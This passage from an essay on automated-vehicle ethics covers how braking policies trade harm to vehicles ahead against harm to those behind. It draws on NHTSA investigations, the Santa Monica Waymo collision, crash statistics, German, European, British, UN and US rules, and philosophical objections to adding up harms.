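The totals are almost equal, but the low threshold puts all the harm on people behind and the high threshold puts nearly all of it on people ahead. If the engineers gave harm to people behind a weight of 2, the totals would be 2.00 for the low threshold and 1.10 for the high one, and they would choose the high threshold. An engineer who sets the threshold by trial and error, perhaps to stop passengers complaining about jolts, makes much the same choice without writing down a weight.

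Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. Waiting for more data can too, but it leaves less distance for braking. At the speed of the car in Tempe, a vehicle travels 19 metres during a one-second wait.

### Needless braking and the traffic behind

NHTSA's investigations show that the harm from a needless stop varies greatly. In May 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025). In both cases the car had braked for a road user who was not ahead of it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), a letter to the company, describes the risk as particularly acute for people behind the car, who cannot reasonably anticipate such braking or react to it.

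The inquiry ended in March 2025. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user. Three of the collisions caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software on all 258 vehicles. The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) gives two examples of when a car might brake hard unexpectedly: a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk, and a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind.

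Braking for the cyclist could have resulted from a threshold that was too low, which protected someone nearby slightly more but put people behind at risk. Braking because a motorcyclist is approaching from behind is harder to explain as a trade-off, since it endangers the person the car has detected. It would be justified under hardly any set of harm weights. A bad prediction is the more likely cause, and changing the weights would not fix that.

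A much larger inquiry, into 695,000 Teslas, ended in June 2026 without a recall. Drivers had complained that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds with nothing ahead, often where shadows fell on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that investigators found no collisions, and that the braking did not close the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause one. After software updates, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency judged the demonstrated hazard low but did not rule out a defect.

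Automatic emergency braking systems in ordinary cars can also brake needlessly. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints about this in Honda CR-Vs and Accords, and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Some owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the fault or called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with three reported crashes and eight injuries. The agency moved both inquiries to a more detailed engineering analysis.

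The number of false alarms therefore poorly predicts the harm they cause. The Tesla inquiry collected reports on about 25,900 cars without finding a crash, while 258 Zoox vehicles contributed to four crashes. Tesla drivers could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and typically did. The harm also depends on who is behind the braking vehicle, since a motorcyclist has far less protection than a driver.

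### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

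The Robot Report said the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from March, uses video from the taxi and a school camera. It confirms the initial speed of 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

If Waymo's figures are right, the taxi's advantage came mostly from reacting sooner. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², a human who starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the taxi hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. The lower impact speed is a real benefit to the child. An attentive driver is also a demanding benchmark, since many human drivers are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

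But the comparison appears to start the human driver at the same 17 mph, and the approach speed may have mattered more than the braking. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). If the taxi had braked just as hard from the same place at 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the taxi had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

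In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the taxi exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children around. The agency does not appear to have published an outcome, and NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. The facts are not fully settled either, since NHTSA's opening document describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the later account places it in a queue at a stop sign. A careful driver passing a queue of cars outside a school might expect a child to get out of one.

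Waymo's comparison supports the claim that the taxi met a limited standard, by hitting the child less hard than an attentive driver would have from the same speed. It doesn't show how the policy trades one person's safety against another's. The taxi was empty and NTSB mentions no vehicle close behind, so hard braking endangered nobody, and almost any harm weights would have led to the same response. The ethical question in this case is how much travel time a taxi should give up to protect children it cannot yet see.

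### Injury crashes by type of road user

One collision also can't show how often a policy hurts people. In September 2026, Waymo announced results for more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, in five US metropolitan areas. On its safety data page, Waymo explains the method:

1. It counts the crashes that it has to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved.
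2. It calculates a human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most.
3. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them never reach the police.
4. It multiplies the human rate by its own mileage, which gives the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

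Its taxis had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than this benchmark, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These are the figures for several types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
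| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The correction for unreported crashes affects the last row most. A separate calculation without it gives a reduction of about 23 percent in rear-end crashes, but still about 89 percent in pedestrian crashes. Some correction is fair, since the company has to report every alleged injury and human drivers do not.

Other comparisons also favour the taxis. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's taxis had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven cars. This comparison addresses the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*,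 cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Rear-end crashes make up about 17 percent of injury crashes in the human benchmark but 48 percent of Waymo's. The Waymo was probably the car in front in most of its rear-end crashes. Jang analysed federal crash filings for all operators of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front. For human-driven cars, the ratio is one to one.

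This could mean that driverless cars are very good at not hitting what is ahead, or that they brake in ways that get them hit, or both. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could distort the ratio but finds no sign of it, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven cars (52 percent of cases compared with 65 percent). But that check is weak, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

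### Why a lower total does not settle how risk is shared

All the road users in the table are better off than they would be with average human drivers, which is a strong argument for the taxis. This does not show that the remaining risk is divided fairly, because the same software could run with settings that divide the risk differently.

Suppose a gentler braking policy would lead to 12 pedestrian crashes and 60 rear-end crashes over the same distance, compared with 7 and 88 under the current policy. The gentler policy would have fewer crashes in total, but a pedestrian crash is usually worse. If one pedestrian crash counts as much as six rear-end crashes, the current policy is better. If it counts as much as five, the gentler one is. Both policies would be far safer than the human benchmark of 93 pedestrian crashes and 169 rear-end crashes, so comparing them with human drivers cannot show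 which weight is right.

No one can infer the weights in the software from the crash counts either. A large share of rear-end crashes could come from a high weight on pedestrians, a low alarm threshold, poor predictions or other drivers following too closely. A learned policy may not contain a separate weight at all. Crash records also show what the car did but not the options it had. Companies keep changing their software, so 270 million miles of driving do not test a single policy.

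The records contain too little about injuries to calculate total harm. Federal filings give only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt or how badly each was hurt. Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but this is the estimated number of crashes avoided, assuming each would have injured at least one person.

Empty cars also make injuries harder to compare. Jang compared 167 serious driverless crashes with human ones, and 52 percent of the driverless cars had no passenger. Someone was injured in 14 percent of the crashes with an empty car, 44 percent of those with a passenger, and 66 percent of the human crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. That part of the difference is a real advantage, but it does not show that driverless cars brake better.

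The written accounts come from the companies that operate the cars, and their wording can affect the analysis. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. The main rear-end analysis therefore relies on the contact data.

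The cars' own logs would be better evidence of how a policy handles trade-offs. In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA requested monthly counts of braking above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). For each collision under investigation, it also requested the peak deceleration, video, and the software's predicted paths for other road users, with its confidence in those predictions. Investigators could use these records to estimate the collision risk implied by the software's predictions when the car braked. To work out how much the policy protects people behind the car, they would also need records of similar situations in which the car braked gently or not at all, which NHTSA did not request in the letter.

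## What the law requires of braking decisions and harm weights

As of December 2026, no public rule fixes how a car should weigh harm to the vehicle ahead against harm to the vehicle behind. German and European Union law forbids a few kinds of weighting, and the British, United Nations and US standards set levels of safety. If a public rule did fix the weights, a developer could call a driving policy ethically aligned by showing that it followed the rule, and anyone who disliked the weights could ask a legislature to change them.

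### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, led by a former constitutional judge, to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017), sets out 20 rules. Rule 9 covers crashes that a car cannot avoid, and it has four parts:

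- The car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes spare three people and hit one. The commission answers that when engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of the person it eventually harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defend minimizing total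 harm in much the same way, and Nida-Rümelin spoke to the commission as an outside expert.

The Ethics Commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It considered an exception for cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Choosing the action that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable in those cases, but the members could not agree and asked for more research. A three-car emergency is arguably one of these unresolved cases, since all three cars are in danger from the moment car 1 brakes, and car 2 does not endanger a bystander.

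The members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the head of the consumer federation. Nobody came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists, which weakens any claim that everyone affected by the rules agrees with them.

The commission's rules do not bind anyone, but parts of them became law in 2021, when Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Section 1e requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

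1. Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If some harm is unavoidable, it takes account of how important the threatened interests are, and puts human life first.
3. If harm to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight people by personal characteristics.

Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, and it did not require cars to save the larger number either. A 2022 decree added that if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it must not rank those people's protection below that of its occupants. The rule was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their own occupants first.

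### European recommendations and European law

An expert group appointed by the European Commission, which included Bonnefon, published 20 recommendations in September 2020. Geisslinger and colleagues later designed their planner to follow them. The group recommended that automated cars should cause no more physical harm than human drivers do, either overall or to any one category of road user, such as cyclists. Waymo's taxis would meet this standard, based on the company's published crash figures.

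The group also wanted cars to reduce existing inequalities, for example by behaving more cautiously around pedestrians and cyclists. It suggested that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can count as ethical if it follows from how the car distributes risk at all times to promote safety and equality between categories of road user. It did not propose a rule for whom to hit in a dilemma.

This approach suits braking well, because a car makes the same kind of decision in heavy traffic as in an emergency, where the stakes are higher. But equality depends on whether risk is measured per kilometre or per hour. If cyclists average 15 km/h and cars 45 km/h, equal risk per kilometre gives people in cars three times the cyclists' risk per hour. The recommendation also gives no basis for choosing between car 1 and car 3, because their occupants belong to the same category.

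The binding European text is Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Like German law, it forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and forbids ranking people outside the car below those inside. Under the regulation, the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should also take the vulnerability of road users into account. European law therefore calls for some extra care for pedestrians and cyclists, but the regulation does not specify how much.

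### The British and United Nations standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The government must consult groups that represent road users and road safety as well as the industry, which gives more of the affected people a say than the German commission did. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain and set a target of bringing the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

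This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but it is less useful for harm weights. A careful human has perhaps a second to react and does not know the mass of the car behind or how well its driver will brake. Human drivers have no established skill of choosing between car 1 and car 3 that an automated car could match.

United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. It applies in the European Union, Britain and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. UN negotiators drafted a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in 2026. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after countries receive notice, so Regulation 157 remains the main UN text in force.

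Under Regulation 157, the car must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. In an emergency it may brake as hard as it can, if necessary. The condition about causing another collision is closer to the three-car problem than anything in the German or European texts, because it covers cases where avoiding one crash would cause a second, but it does not settle which crash to accept.

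### What the US standard requires

The US standard for automatic emergency braking gives far more numbers. Its current text is in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations). These are the main track tests:

| Test | Speed of the tested car (km/h) | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
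| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Car 12–40 metres ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 | No contact |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | No contact |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | No contact |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 | No contact |
| Steel plate, or a gap between two parked cars | 80 | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

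Outside these tests, the system must still brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The standard does not specify how hard it must brake.

None of the tests includes a car behind the tested car, so the two false-alarm tests in the last row are the only ones that protect people in a following car, and they do so indirectly. The other tests reward hard braking. In the most demanding version of the third test, both cars travel at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.5 g. If the tested car starts to brake one second later, it must decelerate at roughly 6 m/s² to avoid contact, which is close to the full braking that Wang and colleagues call "non-ethical".

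No carmaker has to meet the standard yet. NHTSA made small corrections to it in November 2024 and denied the industry's other requests for changes. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

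NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, announced a proposal to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the final rule could give more weight to people in the vehicles behind.

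*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. Almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the dispute is mainly about how well it must work.

Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a 2026 proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for driverless cars. The proposal concerns equipment and does not address how hard the software brakes. NHTSA also plans to ask the public how it should test automated driving.

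### The regulator's price for deaths and injuries

Regulators weigh deaths against injuries when they decide whether a rule is worth its cost. NHTSA estimated that the braking standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The standard would cost $354 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most of that money pays for software, and the rest pays for a second sensor in the 5 percent of vehicles that need one.

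To compare the standard's costs with its benefits, NHTSA converted the injuries into "equivalent lives". The standard costs between $550,000 and $680,000 per equivalent life saved, depending on how heavily the agency discounts future benefits. Both figures are far below the $11.6 million at which the transport department values a life, so the standard easily passes the cost-benefit test.

The published totals also give a rough exchange rate between injuries and deaths:

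1. Dividing $354 million by $550,000 gives about 644 equivalent lives.
2. Subtracting the 362 deaths leaves 282 equivalent lives for the injuries.
3. Dividing 24,321 injuries by 282 gives about 86 injuries per death.

The agency's own rate must be somewhat lower than 86, because the 644 is a discounted figure and the 362 is not.

If 86 injuries count as one death, the rear-end crashes of 2019 were equivalent to about 8,500 deaths and the pedestrian crashes to about 7,200, although pedestrian crashes killed far more people. Counting fewer injuries as one death would widen the gap. But 86 is an average over all kinds of injuries, and pedestrians' injuries are usually worse than the sore necks typical of rear-end crashes. With separate rates for mild and severe injuries, the pedestrian crashes could have the higher total.

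The regulator used this exchange rate to help justify the standard, but the tests don't include it. A car that touches the pedestrian dummy fails, even if stopping in time would have caused 86 neck injuries in the traffic behind. A developer who wanted an official source for a harm weight could use the regulator's figures, but the regulator has never proposed them for that purpose.

### Weights based on occupants or vehicle type

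A developer could weight each car by the number of people in it. The wording of the German and European rules seems to allow this, because a headcount is not a personal characteristic like age or gender. The British and US texts do not address it.

The Ethics Commission would probably find headcount weights harder to accept. Suppose car 2 must hit either a car with one person in it or a car with four, and each person would suffer the same harm. If car 2 chose at random, all five would have a 50 percent chance of being in the crash. With headcount weights, it would always hit the person travelling alone. That lowers the risk to 20 percent for someone equally likely to be any of the five, but raises it to 100 percent for someone who always drives alone. The weights therefore fail the commission's condition that the program reduce everyone's risk equally.

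Weights by vehicle type could be lawful or unlawful, depending on their purpose. Extra weight for a motorcyclist fits the European requirement to consider vulnerability, but extra weight for the automated car's own occupants conflicts with both the German decree and the European regulation if it gives other people's lives lower priority.

None of these texts expressly forbids a manufacturer from making its cars favour other cars of the same make, because the people in those cars are outside the braking vehicle and the make of a car is not a personal characteristic. Other laws might forbid it. This gap would matter if cars exchanged harm weights by radio, as Sidorenko and colleagues propose.

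The ban on using personal characteristics is also hard to enforce for a learned policy. A network that imitates human drivers may learn to brake earlier for children, which is lawful in ordinary driving and probably desirable. But the German ban applies only once harm to one life or another is unavoidable, and a network may have no internal boundary between the two situations. An inspector would have to test it with pairs of emergencies that differ only in the pedestrian's age. Wang and colleagues' network would pass because it has no information about people.

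The Ethics Commission's rule on machine learning allows systems that keep learning while they drive only if they make driving safer and do not undermine the other rules. Its wording does not cover networks that stop learning before they are used on the road, as most driving policies do.

### Hitting the car ahead to spare the car behind

In the tied example, car 2 could brake at 6.6 m/s² but brakes at 4.0, hitting car 1 and sparing car 3. Ordinary traffic law is unlikely to excuse this choice. German road traffic regulations require drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. They also forbid hard braking without a compelling reason, but a car stopping just ahead is clearly a compelling reason. The rear car is normally at fault in such collisions, so car 2 would be at fault for hitting car 1 but not for being hit by car 3. A manufacturer that expects to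 pay for its cars' mistakes therefore has a reason to make them brake hard, even when gentle braking would do slightly less total harm.

Regulation 157 is more flexible. Car 2 can avoid car 1 only by letting car 3 hit it, so the duty to avoid a collision "without causing another one" arguably does not apply. That leaves a general duty to minimise risks to the car's occupants and other road users. A developer could argue that either gentle or hard braking meets this duty.

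The US tests would not detect the behaviour, because car 2 would have no car behind it on the test track and would brake hard and pass. The test range also starts at 12 metres, so it excludes the emergencies that Wang and colleagues simulated, with gaps of 5 to 10 metres. However, according to the eCFR, a system that "adjusts its performance" so that it will not meet the requirements must notify the driver with a warning light. Read strictly, this clause might cover a car that brakes less because somebody is close behind, but it appears under malfunctions, and NHTSA probably did not have this case in mind.

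The rules give more guidance on driving before an emergency than during one. Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres. The simulated vehicles were much closer together and going faster, so a car that followed this rule would rarely be in such an emergency unless another driver had just cut in. The Ethics Commission likewise wanted designers to prevent critical situations.

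A minimum gap still leaves many choices open. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that ordinary decisions about distance and braking determine how much risk each person bears. The German and European bans on weighting apply only when harm to human life is unavoidable, so they do not cover most of these decisions.

### Breaking traffic rules for safety

Sometimes the safest action is illegal. Suppose an automated car has stopped at a red light with an empty junction ahead, and a lorry behind it is braking too late. If the car rolls 5 metres over the line, the lorry has that much more room to stop. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², this is enough to prevent a collision in which the lorry would otherwise have hit the car at up to 28 km/h.

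German law requires a driverless car to obey traffic rules and to bring itself to a safe stop if it can continue only by breaking one. This works for a car stuck behind a parked van on a road with a solid centre line, but it does not help a car that has already stopped and is about to be hit. Britain's act is slightly looser, requiring only an "acceptably low" risk of traffic offences. That allows for occasional mistakes but does not clearly permit deliberate violations.

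The European expert group asked policymakers to consider when automated cars should be allowed to break a rule. *Ethics of automated vehicles* develops this idea, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. It argues that existing traffic rules do not suit automated cars and that writing a separate set for them would be inappropriate. It proposes that governments instead define "ethical goal functions", with advice from citizens and other interested groups, and let cars optimise their driving for safety within them. The functions could differ between regions and change over time.

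One objection to exceptions is that other road users rely on the rules. A pedestrian who steps out on a green signal expects cars to stay behind the line. A sensor error could also make a car run a red light to avoid a lorry that isn't there, so exceptions need an alarm threshold, just as emergency braking does. A narrow exception would be easier to defend, for example one that applies only when the way ahead is clear and the car records the reasons for its decision for later inspection.

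An ethical goal function would be the closest thing yet to a public harm weight, but the proposal lets manufacturers vary their cars' driving to suit their "brand values". Letting one brand accelerate more gently than another is harmless, but selling extra protection for a brand's own passengers would conflict with the German and European rules. Publishing the function would not be enough by itself, because Li and Okhrin's experiments showed that the same formula can work well or badly depending on the training method. Regulators would therefore also have to test how the trained cars brake, with a vehicle behind them as well as in front.

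## Objections to treating harm trade-offs as engineering parameters

A public goal function would express the value of each road user's safety as a number that regulators could set and test. Some philosophers object to putting a number on that value at all, whoever sets it.

Suppose two cars brake identically in every possible emergency, but one has a planner with written harm weights and the other has a network that learned by copying human drivers, without anyone writing down weights. An objection to how the cars treat people applies equally to both, so an objection that applies only to the planner must be about writing the weights down. Wang and colleagues' network is an intermediate case because its harm weights appear only in its reward function.

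### Adding up harms to separate people

It can be sensible to accept a painful filling to save a tooth, because the same person has the pain and keeps the tooth. Harming one person for the sake of others is different:

1. Only a benefit to the same person can make up for a harm.
2. If a car injures one person to spare others, the injured person gets nothing in return.
3. A total treats all the harms as if one person suffered them.
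4. A lower total is therefore not enough to justify the injury.

John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. The objection is most convincing when many small harms add up to more than one large harm. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast, and hardly anyone thinks that any number of disappointed viewers would justify leaving him there. A car that followed the US regulator's implied rate of about 86 average injuries per death would let a pedestrian die to prevent 87 such injuries.

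One answer is limited aggregation, which adds harms together only if they are close enough in seriousness. Suppose a pedestrian faces a harm of 0.9 and each of 100 bus passengers faces a harm of 0.01. The passengers' total is 1.0, so a simple sum favours them. A rule that ignores any harm below a tenth of the largest would protect the pedestrian instead. The number of people still matters under this rule, since three people facing 0.4 each would outweigh the pedestrian. But the cutoff is another parameter, and it has odd effects. Ten people facing 0.091 each would outweigh the pedestrian, while a thousand facing 0.089 each would be ignored.

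Trade-offs are harder to judge when one of the harms is only a risk. Suppose gentler braking spares bus passengers a jolt at each stop but each time adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. Many pedestrians would accept that risk, since people take similar ones for convenience every day. Across 100 million stops, however, the gentler braking would kill about ten people, and the chance that it would kill nobody is about 1 in 22,000. The policy looks acceptable when judged by each person's prospects beforehand, but much less so when judged by its outcome, which is about ten deaths in exchange for smoother stops.

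Judging every policy by its outcome would rule out almost all traffic, so designers have to judge policies partly by the risks people face beforehand. This is defensible when the risk is small for everyone and the people who bear it also benefit, but not when the car has detected a particular pedestrian who now has a 20 percent chance of dying. Limits on adding up harms therefore matter more in emergencies than in ordinary driving.

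The objection is also strong when the car could hit a bystander. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that minimising harm ignores whether a person is already involved in the impending crash. They would keep harm minimisation but add constraints based on people's rights or claims. In the three-car emergency, everyone is arguably involved and the harms are similar, so both limited aggregation and these constraints would usually lead to the same choice as minimising total harm.

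The objection applies equally to the planner and the network. A pedestrian who is sacrificed to spare a few people sore necks has the same complaint whether or not anyone explicitly set how much each harm counts.

### Doing harm and allowing it

A total also leaves out how the harm comes about. In *The New Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard compares two cases in which Bob will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and he can move it only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man called Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob may not push the boulder in the first case but may drive on in the second. Both actions end with Victor dead and Bob alive, so a total cannot distinguish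 them.

Woollard explains the difference between doing and allowing harm in terms of what it means for a person's body to belong to them. On this account, others must not be free to damage it, so there is a constraint against doing harm. The person also cannot be under a constant duty to use it to help others, so allowing harm is sometimes permissible.

Woollard applies the distinction to a car that is taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will kill the pedestrian if it continues. Equal harm weights give a tie, but Woollard thinks the car clearly must stop. Her blog post *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* credits the philosopher Frances Kamm with the original version of the case. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports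 that Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance as early as 1996.

A designer could count harm the car does three times as heavily as harm it allows. The car would then stop for a pedestrian if it were carrying one or two dying patients, but would run the pedestrian over if it were carrying four. Many people who accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm would want the car to stop in that case too, so they need a constraint rather than a larger weight.

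One reply is that the distinction applies only to agents. Woollard discusses the view that driverless cars are more like natural disasters than people, and lightning violates nobody's rights. She answers that people can do harm through objects. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to steer away, the driver does harm without intending it or moving. It is less clear who, if anyone, counts as doing what a driverless car does. Woollard thinks society may have to settle this by convention.

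A car that runs into another car does harm even if its driver does nothing, as in the example of the frightened driver. In the tied example, car 2 therefore does harm if it brakes gently and hits car 1. If doing harm instead meant pressing a pedal, braking hard would be the more active choice, and hitting car 1 would only be a failure to brake enough.

Being hit from behind is harder to classify. If car 2 slows down and car 3 runs into it, car 2's braking is part of the cause. But drivers are expected to leave enough room, so most people would say that car 3 caused the crash. On that view, car 2 should brake hard even if gentle braking would do slightly less total harm. The answer might change if the cars were driving close together and coordinating their braking by radio, because car 3 would then be relying on car 2. If both options count as doing harm, the case is more like Philippa Foot's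 original trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley must hit either five people or one, and few people object to choosing by the number of people hit.

The distinction also applies to nonfatal harms. Kamm (2024) notes that a similar problem can arise when the choice is between significant harm to a larger group and significant harm to a smaller one. But sore necks may not be serious enough to require a strict constraint.

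An owner has less reason to refuse to let a car help when it is empty. Woollard discusses Geoff Keeling's case of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could deflect him, but only by hitting and killing him. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard replies that a car's body does not belong to the car in the way a person's body belongs to the person, so if intervening is permissible at all, regulators could reasonably require it of empty cars. The case is different when the car has passengers, because using it as a shield also endangers them without their having chosen it. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's sample of serious crashes had no passenger, so this difference could matter in practice.

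The objection also applies to a learned network. Its designers may not have intended it to hit the car ahead, but the frightened driver had no such intention either. Engineers could express the distinction through the separate collision terms in Wang and colleagues' reward function, but only as a numerical penalty.

### Values without a common scale

Weighting one value against another makes sense only if some amount of the first is worth a certain amount of the second. Critics say that some values have no such equivalence. Evans and colleagues hold that human dignity is too complex for a machine to compute. Nassim JafariNaimi, whose work Nyholm discusses, objects that the usual crash dilemmas reduce ethics to quantities, when real situations are uncertain and have long-term consequences.

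The best reply is that a car has to brake at some rate, so it trades harms against each other whether or not anyone believes they share a common scale. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, describes Barbara Fried's example of a city considering a new stadium. Construction always carries some risk of death, and the difficult question is how much to spend on safety. If the city rejects a $2 million measure with a one-in-ten chance of saving a worker's life, it acts as if saving a life were worth less than $20 million. Similarly, a car that brakes hard only when the chance that a pedestrian is there is at least 2 percent acts as if hitting a pedestrian were as bad as 50 needless hard stops.

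But a policy can imply an exchange rate between collisions and hard stops that its engineers don't endorse. Knox and colleagues' review showed that engineers who tune a reward function by trial and error can end up with a rate that nobody would defend. A policy may also imply more than one rate. If a network brakes hard once the risk of hitting a pedestrian reaches 2 percent on one street but 5 percent on a similar street, its behavior equates a collision with 50 hard stops on the first street and 20 on the second. A strict constraint implies no finite rate, because no number of hard stops could justify violating it.

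Once engineers have calculated the rate of harm and decided to keep it, they can no longer call the harm an accident. They owe other people a reason for that decision, even if the reason is only that every alternative was worse.

Philosophers test whether two options are exactly equal or merely hard to compare by slightly improving one of them. If the options were equal, the improved one should now be better. In the tied three-car example, a 0.08 m/s reduction in total harm seemed too small to justify involving car 3. This suggests that the two options were never exactly equal, and that harms to different people can be compared only roughly. A defender of the common scale can reply that the crash model is too imprecise for such a small difference to mean anything.

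On either explanation, a designer should not let a difference in the second decimal place determine who gets hit. When the totals fall within a certain margin of each other, the car could treat the comparison as undecided and follow ordinary traffic conventions. This part of the objection applies mainly to the planner, which makes the comparison look more precise than it is. The network avoids this false precision, but it still trades one harm against another, and its designers may not know at what rate.

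### Writing duties as constraints

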